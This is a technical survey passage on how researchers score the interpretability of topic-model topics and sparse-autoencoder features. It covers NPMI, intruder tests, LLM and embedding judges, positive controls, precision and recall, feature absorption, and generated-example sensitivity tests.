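Running ten trials on every feature of a 32,000-feature dictionary would take people about 1,800 hours at 20 seconds a trial, so researchers look for automatic scores. They usually justify these by showing that they correlate with human scores. Developers of topic models relied on that justification for about a decade, but it did not hold up well when researchers later checked it on newer models.

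### Counting words that occur together

The usual automatic measure of a topic's coherence is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. The idea behind it is that words from one theme tend to appear near each other. A program slides a window, often ten words long, over a large reference collection and counts how many windows contain each word and each pair of words. For two words *a* and *b*,

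NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] / (−log P(*a*, *b*))

Here P(*a*) is the share of windows that contain *a*, and P(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. The numerator compares how often the words appear together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −log P(*a*, *b*) keeps the result between −1 for words that never appear together and 1 for words that only appear together, with 0 for independent words. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

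Suppose "guitar" appears in 1,000 of every million windows and "album" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would share about 2 windows in a million. If they actually share 100, the numerator is log 50, or 3.91, the denominator is 9.21, and the NPMI is 0.42.

The rare words "basidia" and "hyphae" both come from the study of fungi. If each appears in 10 windows per million and they share 5 of them, their NPMI is 0.89. That is more than twice the NPMI of "guitar" and "album", although most people would find those two words much easier to connect.

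NPMI became standard after Lau and colleagues found that such measures tracked human scores, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. Their evidence came from older models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence than earlier models, and most measured it with NPMI, but none had systematically checked the claim with human raters.

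Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison. They trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles, with fifty topics each. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each topic, either by rating its ten top words on a three-point scale or by finding an intruder mixed in with five of them.

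D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher, and the models differed less on these human tasks than on NPMI. Across individual topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the articles, the reference collection and the human task.

To estimate how often the metric would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of fifty topics, treated them as the output of two models, and compared them by NPMI and by human scores. Depending on the setup, 31% to 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI did not appear in the human scores. The best variant of another co-occurrence metric still had a rate of 19%.

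Some of the mismatch comes from rare words, as the fungus example suggests. Raters said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, although the metrics still exaggerated the differences between models. Three topics from the New York Times show other ways the measures disagree.

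| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating (out of 3) | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic comes from reports of company earnings. Raters scored it low but usually found the intruder, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. The second poses the biggest problem for human testing. Its words belong together in this collection because they come from the newspaper's property listings, and NPMI was arguably a better guide to it than the raters. The third is obvious to anyone who has read local news, but its words seldom appear within ten words of each other.

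### Asking a chatbot for the intruders

Language models can copy the human tasks more closely than word counts can. In *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) a topic's top words and asked it to name the topic in one word and list every word that did not fit that name. If ChatGPT flags 3 of 10 words, the topic scores 0.7. In a second task, it rated how useful the topic was for finding documents, with a maximum score of 3. The experiments cost less than a dollar in total.

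This is quite different from Chang and colleagues' test because nobody plants an intruder, so there is no right answer to check the chatbot against and no chance level. The score also depends on the name the chatbot chooses. If it calls a topic "baseball", it may flag "season" and "coach", which it would have kept under "sport". This version therefore lacks one advantage of intruder tests, which is that they do not depend on a description.

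The two chatbot scores also agreed poorly with each other. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics per model, LDA scored 0.225 on intrusion and 1.3 on rating, while ETM scored 0.452 and 0.7. ETM's topics therefore looked twice as coherent as LDA's on intrusion but about half as good on rating. A score of 0.225 also means that ChatGPT flagged more than three-quarters of the words in LDA's topics, which is hard to reconcile with the human raters who found LDA's topics in other collections quite clear. The intrusion scores are therefore weak evidence for Rahimi and colleagues' conclusion that their family of metrics outperforms the older ones. The conclusion may be true of their other measure, in which a language model estimates how much seeing one topic word in a passage helps to predict another.

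### Similarity models in the rater's place

*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the two-alternative forced choice task for image networks. It replaces the human rater with an image-similarity model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that pictures people find alike get similar lists.

The task stays the same. For each of the two new images, the program measures the image's similarity to the references that activate the unit strongly and subtracts its similarity to those that activate it weakly. The program picks the image with the larger difference. For example, if one image has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, and the other has 0.5 to both, the differences are 0.3 and 0, so the program picks the first image. It converts the gap between the differences into a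 probability of being right, and the average of these probabilities over many trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Once the pictures have been converted to numbers, each trial takes little arithmetic, so a researcher can score every unit in a network instead of a few hundred. But a similarity model compares whole pictures, so a new photograph of a bird will resemble the reference pictures for a feather unit for reasons that may have nothing to do with feathers. Human raters can make the same mistake, which would make the score agree with theirs more often without making it a better test of the unit.

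Paulo and Belrose carried the idea over to text under the name of example embedding scoring. An embedding model turns each passage, with its activating tokens marked, into a vector. The scorer takes *N* passages *e*ᵢ⁺ that activate the feature, all from one activation decile, and *N* random passages *e*ᵢ⁻ that do not. It also takes one new passage of each kind, the queries *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, and computes

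Δ⁺ = (1/*N*) [Σᵢ cos(*q*⁺, *e*ᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ cos(*q*⁺, *e*ᵢ⁻)]

Δ⁻ = (1/*N*) [Σᵢ cos(*q*⁻, *e*ᵢ⁻) − Σᵢ cos(*q*⁻, *e*ᵢ⁺)]

Each Δ measures how much closer a query is to its own group than to the other. After many draws, the scorer summarises the results as an AUROC, the probability that an activating query is relatively closer to the activating passages than a non-activating query is. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

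Paulo and Belrose found that off-the-shelf embedding models did badly at this, and they suspect this was partly because the models could not interpret the marks around the activating tokens. They therefore fine-tuned a small embedding model on 100 sets of passages for each of about 300 features. Each set had nine activating passages, nine non-activating passages, and one query of each kind. The training pulled each query closer to the passages of its own feature. The features came from a different network so that the test passages would not appear in the training data.

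Fine-tuning raised the correlation with human intrusion scores from 0.42 to 0.78. The table also lists three scores that need a large language model. In detection, the model reads a description of the feature and predicts whether a passage activates it. In fuzzing, the model reads the description and predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human intrusion scores |
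|---|---|
| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.42 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Intruder test with an LLM judge | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.78 |

With roughly 110 features, the last three rows are too close to rank. Fuzzing matched the human ranking of features as well as the LLM's own intruder test did, even though fuzzing depends on a written description and Paulo and Belrose designed the intruder test to avoid one. Descriptions may still confuse the measurement of a single feature.

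Some of the fine-tuned model's success may also come from fuzzing. Paulo and Belrose trained it only on features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so it learned to recognize coherent features from examples selected using those scores. Its scores correlate more strongly with fuzzing (0.87) than with human ratings. The correlation with fuzzing was 0.90 in an autoencoder for the larger model Gemma 2 9B, but no people rated those features, so this is only evidence that two automatic scores agree.

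Embedding scores avoid one problem of the odd-one-out format, because they don't depend on which group supplies the intruder. When the two groups came from different activation deciles of the same feature, an LLM judge found weakly activating intruders among strongly activating passages far more easily than the reverse. However, the AUROC of the embedding scores reached only about 0.7, even for the most distant deciles.

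### Language models on the same trials as people

The closest substitute for a human rater is a language model that completes the same trials. Paulo and Belrose gave five models the intruder task and compared their scores for each feature with the human raters' scores.

| LLM judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
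| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

The paper reports two correlations for Claude, a rank correlation over 105 features and an ordinary correlation over 56. The figures for the other four models cover the same 56 features. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a newer judge might do better.

Noise in the human scores limits how high these correlations can go. If features differ in their true scores with an intraclass correlation of ρ, the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences is

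*m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

for *m* trials per feature. With ρ = 0.3, this is 0.87 for 15 human trials and 0.98 for the 100 trials that each LLM answered. A judge whose true scores matched the human ones exactly would therefore correlate with them at only √(0.87 × 0.98), or 0.92, if it answered different trials. Claude's 0.83 is about nine-tenths of that maximum. The limit also explains why Claude agreed better with QwQ (0.90) than with people, since both models had 100 trials. Dividing 0.90 by the maximum for two such judges, 0.98, gives almost the same result as dividing 0.83 by 0.92.

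Noise cannot explain the 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. The model found only 27% of the intruders, so most of its scores must have been close to the 20% expected from guessing, and a judge that is mostly guessing cannot rank features. A tester who wants to save money with a small model should first check its accuracy on features that people find easy.

The better judges also mostly scored features lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose call this good news because it suggests that the models were not finding convoluted patterns invisible to humans. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a judge could exploit odd patterns in some features, miss obvious themes in others, and still score lower on average. If a tester chooses a pass mark of 50% because it suits human raters, an LLM judge that scores lower will reject some features that people would have passed, even if it ranks all the features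 in the same order.

Language models can also rate coherence directly. In Mendoza-Smith's blinded comparison of dictionaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated each feature from a dashboard of the 15 passages that activated it most, each 16 tokens long with the activating token highlighted. They also proposed a label of one to three words for the feature, or answered "no clear concept".

The two judges' average ratings had a respectable rank correlation of 0.74, and hiding the source of each feature removes one obvious bias. But both judges read the same fifteen passages, so a misleading sample would push both ratings in the same direction, and no people rated the dashboards. The labels are also a reason for caution, because 84% of features in the most compressed dictionary received one even though their average rating was only 2.83. Including dashboards of randomly chosen passages would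 have shown how readily the judges find a concept where there is none.

### When the judge fails

A low score from an automatic judge can be due to the feature or the judge, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Jedryszek and Crook ran into this problem in an early pilot of their protein study, when every feature scored close to chance. They then tested the judge on 20 features known to track a single amino acid, whose intruders should be easy to spot, and it found only 17% of the intruders.

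The cause was a 16-token limit on the judge's answers, combined with a program that expected a bare number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to start explaining and ran out of tokens before giving its answer. With a 512-token limit, its accuracy on the same features was 97%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rose from 13% to 97%. Opus 4.8, a larger one, had scored 86% even with the short limit because it tended to reply with only the number. A tester could have concluded from Sonnet's results alone that the protein model had no interpretable features, or could have missed the fault by using only Opus.

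Jedryszek and Crook's remedy works with any judge. Before the main study, the tester collects positive controls, which are features whose theme she can verify without the judge, such as text features that fire on one particular word. The judge should find the intruder in nearly all the trials built from these features. The tester then builds scrambled trials, in which all five items come from different features, and marks one at random as the intruder. The judge should pick the marked item about one time in five. If it does much better, something about the way she builds trials is revealing the answer.

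She runs both panels again whenever she changes the answer limit, the prompt or the model. In the protein study, scores on the positive controls ranged from 85% to 97% across four differently worded prompts, so wording mattered much less than the answer limit. Including some features of unknown or middling quality also helps to check that the judge can give intermediate scores. The panels gave the following results with the longer limit.

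| Panel | Size | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Features that track one amino acid | 20 features | 97% |
| Best features for six structural or functional concepts | 6 features | 48% |
| Randomly chosen features | 13 features | 29% |
| Scrambled trials | 120 trials | 17% |

The second row is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a protein's structure or function. Three of its six features reached 50%, but all three fired mostly on a single amino acid, so the judge probably succeeded on them for the same reason as on the first panel. A study about context needs positive controls that the judge can solve only by using context. For text, a tester could choose a feature that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, draw the intruders from passages about money, and highlight "bank" in all five passages.

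Easy controls can also miss a fault that only affects hard features. Jedryszek and Crook's judge gave short, confident answers for simple features and reasoned at length about unclear ones, often until it reached the 512-token limit. Outside the small group of features that reappeared reliably after retraining, its answers averaged 473 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. If the judge ran out of space before naming a window, and the trial counted as wrong, the limit would have lowered the scores of the least obvious features. The positive controls could not reveal this, because the judge's answers to them were short. Counting unfinished answers separately and repeating those trials with a higher limit would show whether the limit lowered the scores.

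The judge found intruders more often near the end of the list, but this is a smaller fault. Because the order was random, the bias added noise without favouring particular features. A tester can check for this bias in the scrambled trials, where an unbiased judge should pick each position equally often.

### What agreement with people proves

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgment as the gold standard and consider an LLM judge valid only insofar as it correlates strongly with people. On this view, a correlation of 0.83, close to the 0.87 between the two human raters, is most of the validation a judge needs. A researcher who wants to know how people would score 32,000 features can use the judge's scores as predictions, however the judge arrives at them. If people are relying on a cue in the highlighting, the trials are at fault, and replacing the judge would not fix them.

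Researchers usually want to know whether the features are coherent, and a language-model judge can agree with people without showing that. Suppose a test has 100 features, none of which has a theme, and in 50 of them the intruder's highlights are in an odd place. People and the judge both notice the odd highlights and find 90% of those intruders. On the other 50 features, both guess and find 20%. Their scores will correlate almost perfectly, and half the features will look highly coherent. The correlation is evidence that the judge would reproduce the human result, but neither result measures coherence.

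Something similar may have happened with proteins, where a simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids did as well as the judge. Biologists who also looked at the amino acid letters first would have agreed with both the rule and the judge.

The choice of features to compare can also make agreement look better than it is. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classified features as semantic or not from the tokens most closely tied to each one in the model's weights. Their classifier measured how similar the top tokens are in spelling, how similar their vectors are, and how sharply the feature singles out a few tokens. To check it, they showed Llama 3 70B the top five tokens, without the classifier's label, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. The average kappa between the classifier and Llama was 0.83, and it was similar across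 three language models.

The judge and the classifier used the same tokens, however, so their agreement does not show that the tokens are a good guide to what activates the feature. Liu and Deng also sampled only features that met all three criteria or failed all three. With equal numbers of each, a kappa of 0.83 means that the two agreed on about 91% of features. If half of a dictionary's features fall in between, and the two agree on 60% of those, agreement over the whole dictionary would be about 76%. The check supports using the classifier to pick out clear cases, but it does not measure the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

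The best way to decide between these views is to compare people and the judge again on trials without the suspected cue, for example with highlights copied from a real exemplar or intruders matched on the highlighted word. If only the judge's accuracy falls, the judge was relying on the cue and the earlier agreement was partly luck. If both fall, the original scores were too high for both. If neither falls and the two still rank the features alike, their agreement is much stronger evidence. Comparing the judge's wrong answers with people's also helps, as it does with two human raters.

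Passing this check validates a judge only for the kind of concept in the comparison. Topic modellers measured how well a metric correlated with human ratings on LDA's topics, then relied on that correlation for neural models, whose topics used rarer words. They also used the metric to choose among many versions of a model, which favours versions that the metric overrates. Developers who tune autoencoders to score well with an LLM judge would run the same risk. Having people rate a fresh sample of about a hundred features for each new type of network or dictionary, drawn after tuning is finished, would show whether the judge's scores still track human ones.

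## Precision without recall

In an intruder trial, the feature fires on every input the rater sees except the intruder. The rater almost never sees inputs that show the concept but don't make the feature fire. Whether a feature fires on nearly every recipe in a collection or on only one in a hundred, the rater would see four recipes.

### Two kinds of error

Let *F* be the set of inputs on which a feature fires and *C* the set of inputs that show the concept. Then

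precision = |*F* ∩ *C*| / |*F*|

recall = |*F* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

where the bars count the members of a set. False alarms lower a feature's precision, and misses lower its recall, which many papers call sensitivity. Both figures depend on which concept the tester has in mind and on how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

Precision and recall swap when a researcher scores an explanation instead of a feature. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a collection, 300 of them after one of those two words. As a detector of "stop", the feature has 100% precision and 30% recall. The explanation "fires on the word 'stop'" implies that the feature fires all 1,000 times. This covers all 300 actual firings, so the explanation's recall is 100%, but the other 700 predictions are wrong, so its precision is 30%. A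 paper that reports an explanation with low precision may therefore be describing a feature that misses most of the concept. Below, precision and recall refer to the feature unless the text mentions an explanation.

### Two features with the same intruder score

Suppose a collection of a million passages contains 10,000 recipes. Feature A fires on 9,000 of the recipes and feature B on 100. Both have a precision of 98%, so A also fires on about 184 other passages and B on about two. A's recall is 90% and B's is 1%.

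The probability that all four exemplars in a trial are recipes is 0.98⁴, or 92%, for both features. Raters will therefore do equally well on A and B, and more trials or better raters wouldn't change that. Sampling from every activation decile doesn't help either, because passages that don't activate the feature aren't in any decile.

The missed recipes can still be drawn as random intruders. About 1% of the passages on which B is inactive are recipes, compared with 0.1% for A. Raters can only guess on those trials, which limits B's score to 99.2% and A's to 99.9%. A careful tester would remove intruders that clearly belong to the concept, which would eliminate even this small difference.

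### Narrow features in a protein model

Real dictionaries contain pairs like A and B. Jedryszek and Crook measured how well each of the 17 features that passed their intruder test detects its most common amino acid. They counted a feature as firing when it reached 60% of its maximum activation, then measured recall again at a threshold of 30%. The table shows five of the 17.

| Most common amino acid | Precision | Recall | Recall at the lower threshold |
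|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Proline | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Tyrosine | 100% | 4.4% | 75% |
| Cysteine | 99% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Glutamate | 100% | 0.4% | 4% |

The tryptophan and glutamate features both have perfect precision, and both passed, but the first fires on nearly every tryptophan and the second on one glutamate in 250. The tyrosine feature fires weakly on most tyrosines and strongly on a few, so its recall depends mainly on the threshold. Seven of the 17 features either followed this pattern or fired strongly on nearly all instances of their amino acid. The other ten each fired on at most 18% of instances, even at the lower threshold.

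The feature for the HRD motif detects histidine with 100% precision and 0.3% recall. It detects the motif itself with 53% precision and 39% recall, firing on nine of the 23 motifs in the data. Intruder accuracy does not measure recall in either case.

The test does not measure recall, although recall correlated with the judge's accuracy in this study. Among the 25 features whose firings fell mostly on one amino acid, the rank correlation was 0.77. Recall correlated almost as strongly (0.72) with the accuracy of a simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids and had no information about where a feature is silent. Jedryszek and Crook trace part of the link to weak activations. Their trials covered the whole range of activation strengths, and features with high recall stayed on their own amino acid even when they fired weakly. This accounts for most of the rule's correlation but less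 of the judge's, and they could not fully explain the rest.

### Absorption

A feature can also have gaps that its exemplars don't show. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features of Gemma 2 2B that track the first letter of a word. Spelling is a good test because a computer can check every case. For each letter, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations and then found the dictionary feature that best matched the classifier.

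In one dictionary, the feature for words that start with S had an F1 score of 0.81 and fired on most such words, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was partly aligned with the classifier's direction for S, and it fired about five times as strongly as the main S feature normally does. It therefore contributed about as much along the classifier's direction as the main feature would have.

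To check whether the language model used this information, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, which sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed along the S direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

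Absorption follows from the training objective. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction *p* and "short" by a perpendicular direction *s*, both of length 1. The word "short" then has the activation *p* + *s*, and other S words have *p*. A dictionary with separate entries for *p* and *s* needs both to rebuild "short", at a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second entry's direction is *p* + *s*, that entry alone can rebuild "short", at a penalty of 1. Both dictionaries rebuild every word exactly, so the objective favors the second.

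In Chanin and colleagues' small simulation, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. The average penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate entries and 0.25 with absorption. If training forces every direction to have length 1, the penalty with absorption is 0.27, still lower. The autoencoder they trained on this data learned the absorbed solution, although it had recovered all the features correctly when they occurred independently. Absorption reduces the general feature's recall from 100% to 80%, while its precision stays at 100%.

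The gap can be partial. When the general feature's strength varied in the simulation, its dictionary entry sometimes stayed on for inputs with the specific feature, at about a fifth of its usual level, and sometimes switched off. Some good examples of a concept will then be among the feature's weakest activations, and others will not activate it at all.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and some they trained themselves on two other models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. But they measured absorption only for first letters, so the rate could be quite different for features about subjects such as law or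 cooking.

An intruder test would not reveal the gap at "short". The exemplars would be words like "sugar" and "seven", and a rater who thought of spelling would spot an intruder such as "table". If the tester picked "short" as the intruder, the rater would have to guess, and it would look as if the tester had just chosen a bad intruder.

### Writing new examples

Measuring recall usually requires a label for the concept, so that someone can collect examples of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured it without a label. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and cut each to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new passages that kept whatever the 15 had in common and varied where they varied.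 They then ran ten new passages through the network. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these that activate it.

For a feature that responds to watermelons, the model might write about a sorbet recipe or an eating contest. The prompt contains no description of the feature, and when Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions, the new passages activated the features less often. After inspecting examples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general.

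They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, they kept 2,061. The rest either fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own passages, which would have made the result meaningless. Most of the features they kept had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of their descriptions, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

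Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Six per cent is a modest share, but it would be serious for somebody relying on a particular feature to catch harmful requests. The figure also doesn't cover the other four-fifths of the dictionary, which include its rarest features. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the description score (0.24), so a researcher can't infer one from the other.

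A feature could also have stayed inactive because GPT-4.1-mini had written a bad example. To check, human annotators rated 102 passages against a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. All the features had high description scores.

| Source of the passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, feature silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples, one "unrelated" |
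| Real example of the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The generated passages did nearly as well as the real ones. With 24 real examples, the interval around 83% runs from 64% to 93%, so a moderate difference in quality could have gone unnoticed. Members of the team also did at least some of the rating. Still, if the generated texts had been poor, far more than one of the 62 should have looked unrelated. Short passages are a more likely source of error. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature, and failures were more common in these texts. Tian and colleagues think this may explain three of the eight well-described features that scored zero.

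They also checked for copying, since a model that repeated the examples would make any feature look sensitive. A generated passage shared five or more consecutive tokens with a real example in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real examples. Generated passages resembled each other slightly more than real ones did.

### Larger dictionaries miss more

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma dictionaries with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of passages missed roughly doubled. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire.

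When the test was repeated on seven kinds of autoencoder trained on two language models, larger dictionaries did worse for every kind, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

Screening complicates the comparison because it removed 51% of features from the smallest Gemma dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The trend held when Tian and colleagues changed the cutoff for shortened passages, so screening is unlikely to have produced it.

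Other scores move the opposite way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that larger dictionaries get higher scores for their descriptions. A researcher who chooses a dictionary by such scores will tend to choose a large one, whose features are easier to describe but miss more of the inputs that fit the theme.

### Tests that can reveal a miss

A test can reveal low recall only if it includes inputs that contain the concept but do not activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing, the two most common tests of descriptions, are worse at revealing low recall than they might appear.

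In detection, a judge uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used five activating passages from each decile and 20 random passages that did not activate the feature. The later paper used 100 of each. If the description fits a non-activating passage, the judge will wrongly predict activation, and the score will fall.

But random passages rarely fit the description of a rare concept. Consider A and B again, each with the description "recipes" and a judge that recognises recipes perfectly. Of 100 random passages that don't activate B, about one is a recipe. The judge is then right on 98.5% of the 200 passages for B, which misses 99% of recipes, and on 99.0% for A, which misses 10%. EleutherAI and the later paper both acknowledge that random counterexamples are a weak test.

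Detection works much better for common concepts. The later paper gives the example of a feature that fires on phrases such as "is needed" and was described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". Such verbs occur in a large share of English sentences, so the judge expected the feature to fire on many passages where it did not, and the description scored only 0.43 on detection.

The same feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing, which tests whether the description picks out the correct words. In EleutherAI's version, every passage activates the feature and some have the wrong words marked, so the judge never sees a recipe that doesn't activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses both tests and reports each as an AUC. Using an AUC changes how the judge's answers are summarised but not which passages the judge sees.

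In an older test, simulation, a language model predicts a feature's activation at every token from the feature's description, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Jedryszek and Crook calculated what a perfect predictor of "fires on this amino acid" would score. On random stretches of protein, the median was 0.68 for the seven broader features and 0.08 for the ten narrow ones, so the test exposed the misses. When half of the stretches were the feature's strongest examples, as is customary, the median for the narrow features rose to 0.47. Including the strongest examples hides low recall here for the same reason as in an intruder test.

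Detection would be a better test if the passages that don't activate the feature resembled the ones that do. EleutherAI suggests using passages that activate neighbouring features, meaning features with similar directions in the dictionary. For a narrow "recipes" feature, these passages would include many recipes that don't activate it.

EleutherAI also tested generated examples, asking a language model to write ten passages from a description and counting how many activated the feature. Many descriptions led to passages that did not activate it. The cause may be the language model, the description or the feature. The language model can also leave out part of the concept, for example by always putting "don't" before "stop" and never "won't". Tian and colleagues' method removes the description as a possible cause of failure.

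The most direct way to measure recall is to use a collection in which someone has already labelled the concept. Ten labelled recipes are enough to distinguish A from B, since A will fire on about nine and B most likely on none. First letters and the HRD motif need no human labelling, because a program can find every instance. For most concepts, though, someone must decide what to label before seeing where the feature fires, which unsupervised methods are designed to avoid.

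| Test | Inputs on which the feature is silent | What it reveals about recall |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | One per trial, chosen not to fit | Almost nothing |
| Fuzzing (EleutherAI's version) | None | Almost nothing |
| Detection with random passages | Many, few of which show a rare concept | Low recall for common concepts |
| Detection with similar passages | Many that resemble the exemplars | Low recall for the described concept |
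| Generated passages | Any that fail to activate the feature | Share of close imitations missed |
| Labelled collection | Every labelled example that the feature misses | Recall for the labelled concept |

### Faulty broad features and correct narrow ones

Whether a feature has low recall depends on the concept it is matched to. Suppose the 100 recipes that activate B are all for bread, and the collection has 110 bread recipes. B then has 91% recall as a bread feature, and the mistake was to label it a recipe feature.

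Some features are clearly narrower versions of others. Chanin and colleagues found a pair for the letter L, one that fires on words starting with a capital L and one that fires on words starting with a lowercase l. They consider this harmless because both features are easy to identify and together cover the concept. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, autoencoders contain clusters of closely related features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts.

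"Words that start with S, except 'short'" is not a concept in the same sense. Nobody could predict the exception from the other examples, and it exists only because the dictionary happens to have an entry for "short". The useful distinction is whether the inputs a feature misses differ from those it fires on in a way that a person could state or notice without consulting the feature.

Tian and colleagues' test helps to make this distinction because the language model imitates the exemplars, including their narrower traits. If B's exemplars are all for bread, the new passages will be about bread too, and B will probably fire on them. If B fires on an arbitrary 1% of recipes, the new passages will be ordinary recipes, and its sensitivity will be about 1%. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than low recall for a label that someone else chose, although it could still result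 from a narrower theme that neither the language model nor the annotators could detect.

Jedryszek and Crook's results suggest that such themes exist. They used protein databases to check whether each feature fired more often in the setting named by its written description than its amino acid alone would predict. Nine of the ten narrow features did, but only two of the six broader ones they could test. Most of the narrow features therefore seemed to respond to something specific, such as sites that bind zinc. Yet in the trials where the intruder had the same amino acid under its highlights, the LLM judge did no better than chance.

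That evidence supports a weaker claim than "the feature detects this setting". One feature fires on lysine and arginine at binding or active sites 20 times as often as their overall frequency there would predict, but only 17% of its firings are at such sites. The HRD feature matches its description better but still misses 14 of the 23 motifs. When Jedryszek and Crook excluded every protein that had supplied one of its windows, it fired only twice in the remaining proteins, neither time on the motif. Two firings are too few to confirm or refute the description.

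A tester can look for a narrower theme that raters can see by using a missed example as the intruder, showing them four recipes that activate B and one that does not. If raters find the intruder, they must have seen a difference, and B is probably a narrower concept. If they can only guess, the gap may be arbitrary, or it may follow a pattern that these raters can't see, as with the proteins. It is still unclear which is true of the glutamate feature, which fires on 0.4% of glutamates. Its description says it fires at the start of helices. The database check did not support that, but the database included only seven of its firings.

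## From a score to a claim about the concept

Suppose raters find 85% of the intruders for a feature, and a researcher concludes that the model has learned the concept "recipes" and uses it. Her conclusion combines five claims:

1. The exemplars share something that people can see.
2. The feature fires because of what they share.
3. They share a single theme.
4. The network learned that theme from its training data.
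5. The network uses the feature to produce its output.

The score is direct evidence only that the exemplars share something visible. A feature can meet that condition and fail any of the others.

### Something visible that makes the feature fire

If raters score significantly above chance, they noticed some difference between the intruder and the other items. They may have noticed a shortcut cue instead of a theme, but a tester can rule out most such cues by preparing intruders and exemplars in the same way. The claim about visibility is therefore the easiest of the five to defend.

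Showing that the visible theme makes the feature fire is harder, because exemplars that share one property usually share others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) imagines an autoencoder trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A feature's exemplars might all be about female nurses. Raters would easily spot a passage about a male engineer as the intruder, whether the feature responds to nursing, to women or only to the combination. More exemplars from the same text wouldn't help, since the two properties would still occur together.

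A feature's activation depends only on the input, so the tester can edit a passage, run it through the network again and see whether the feature still fires.

| Edited passage | If it responds to nursing | If it responds to women | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse checked her notes | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The nurse checked his notes | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The pilot checked her notes | Silent | Fires | Silent |

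An edit can make a passage unusual, and a feature may stop activating for that reason, so the tester should try several edits for each property.

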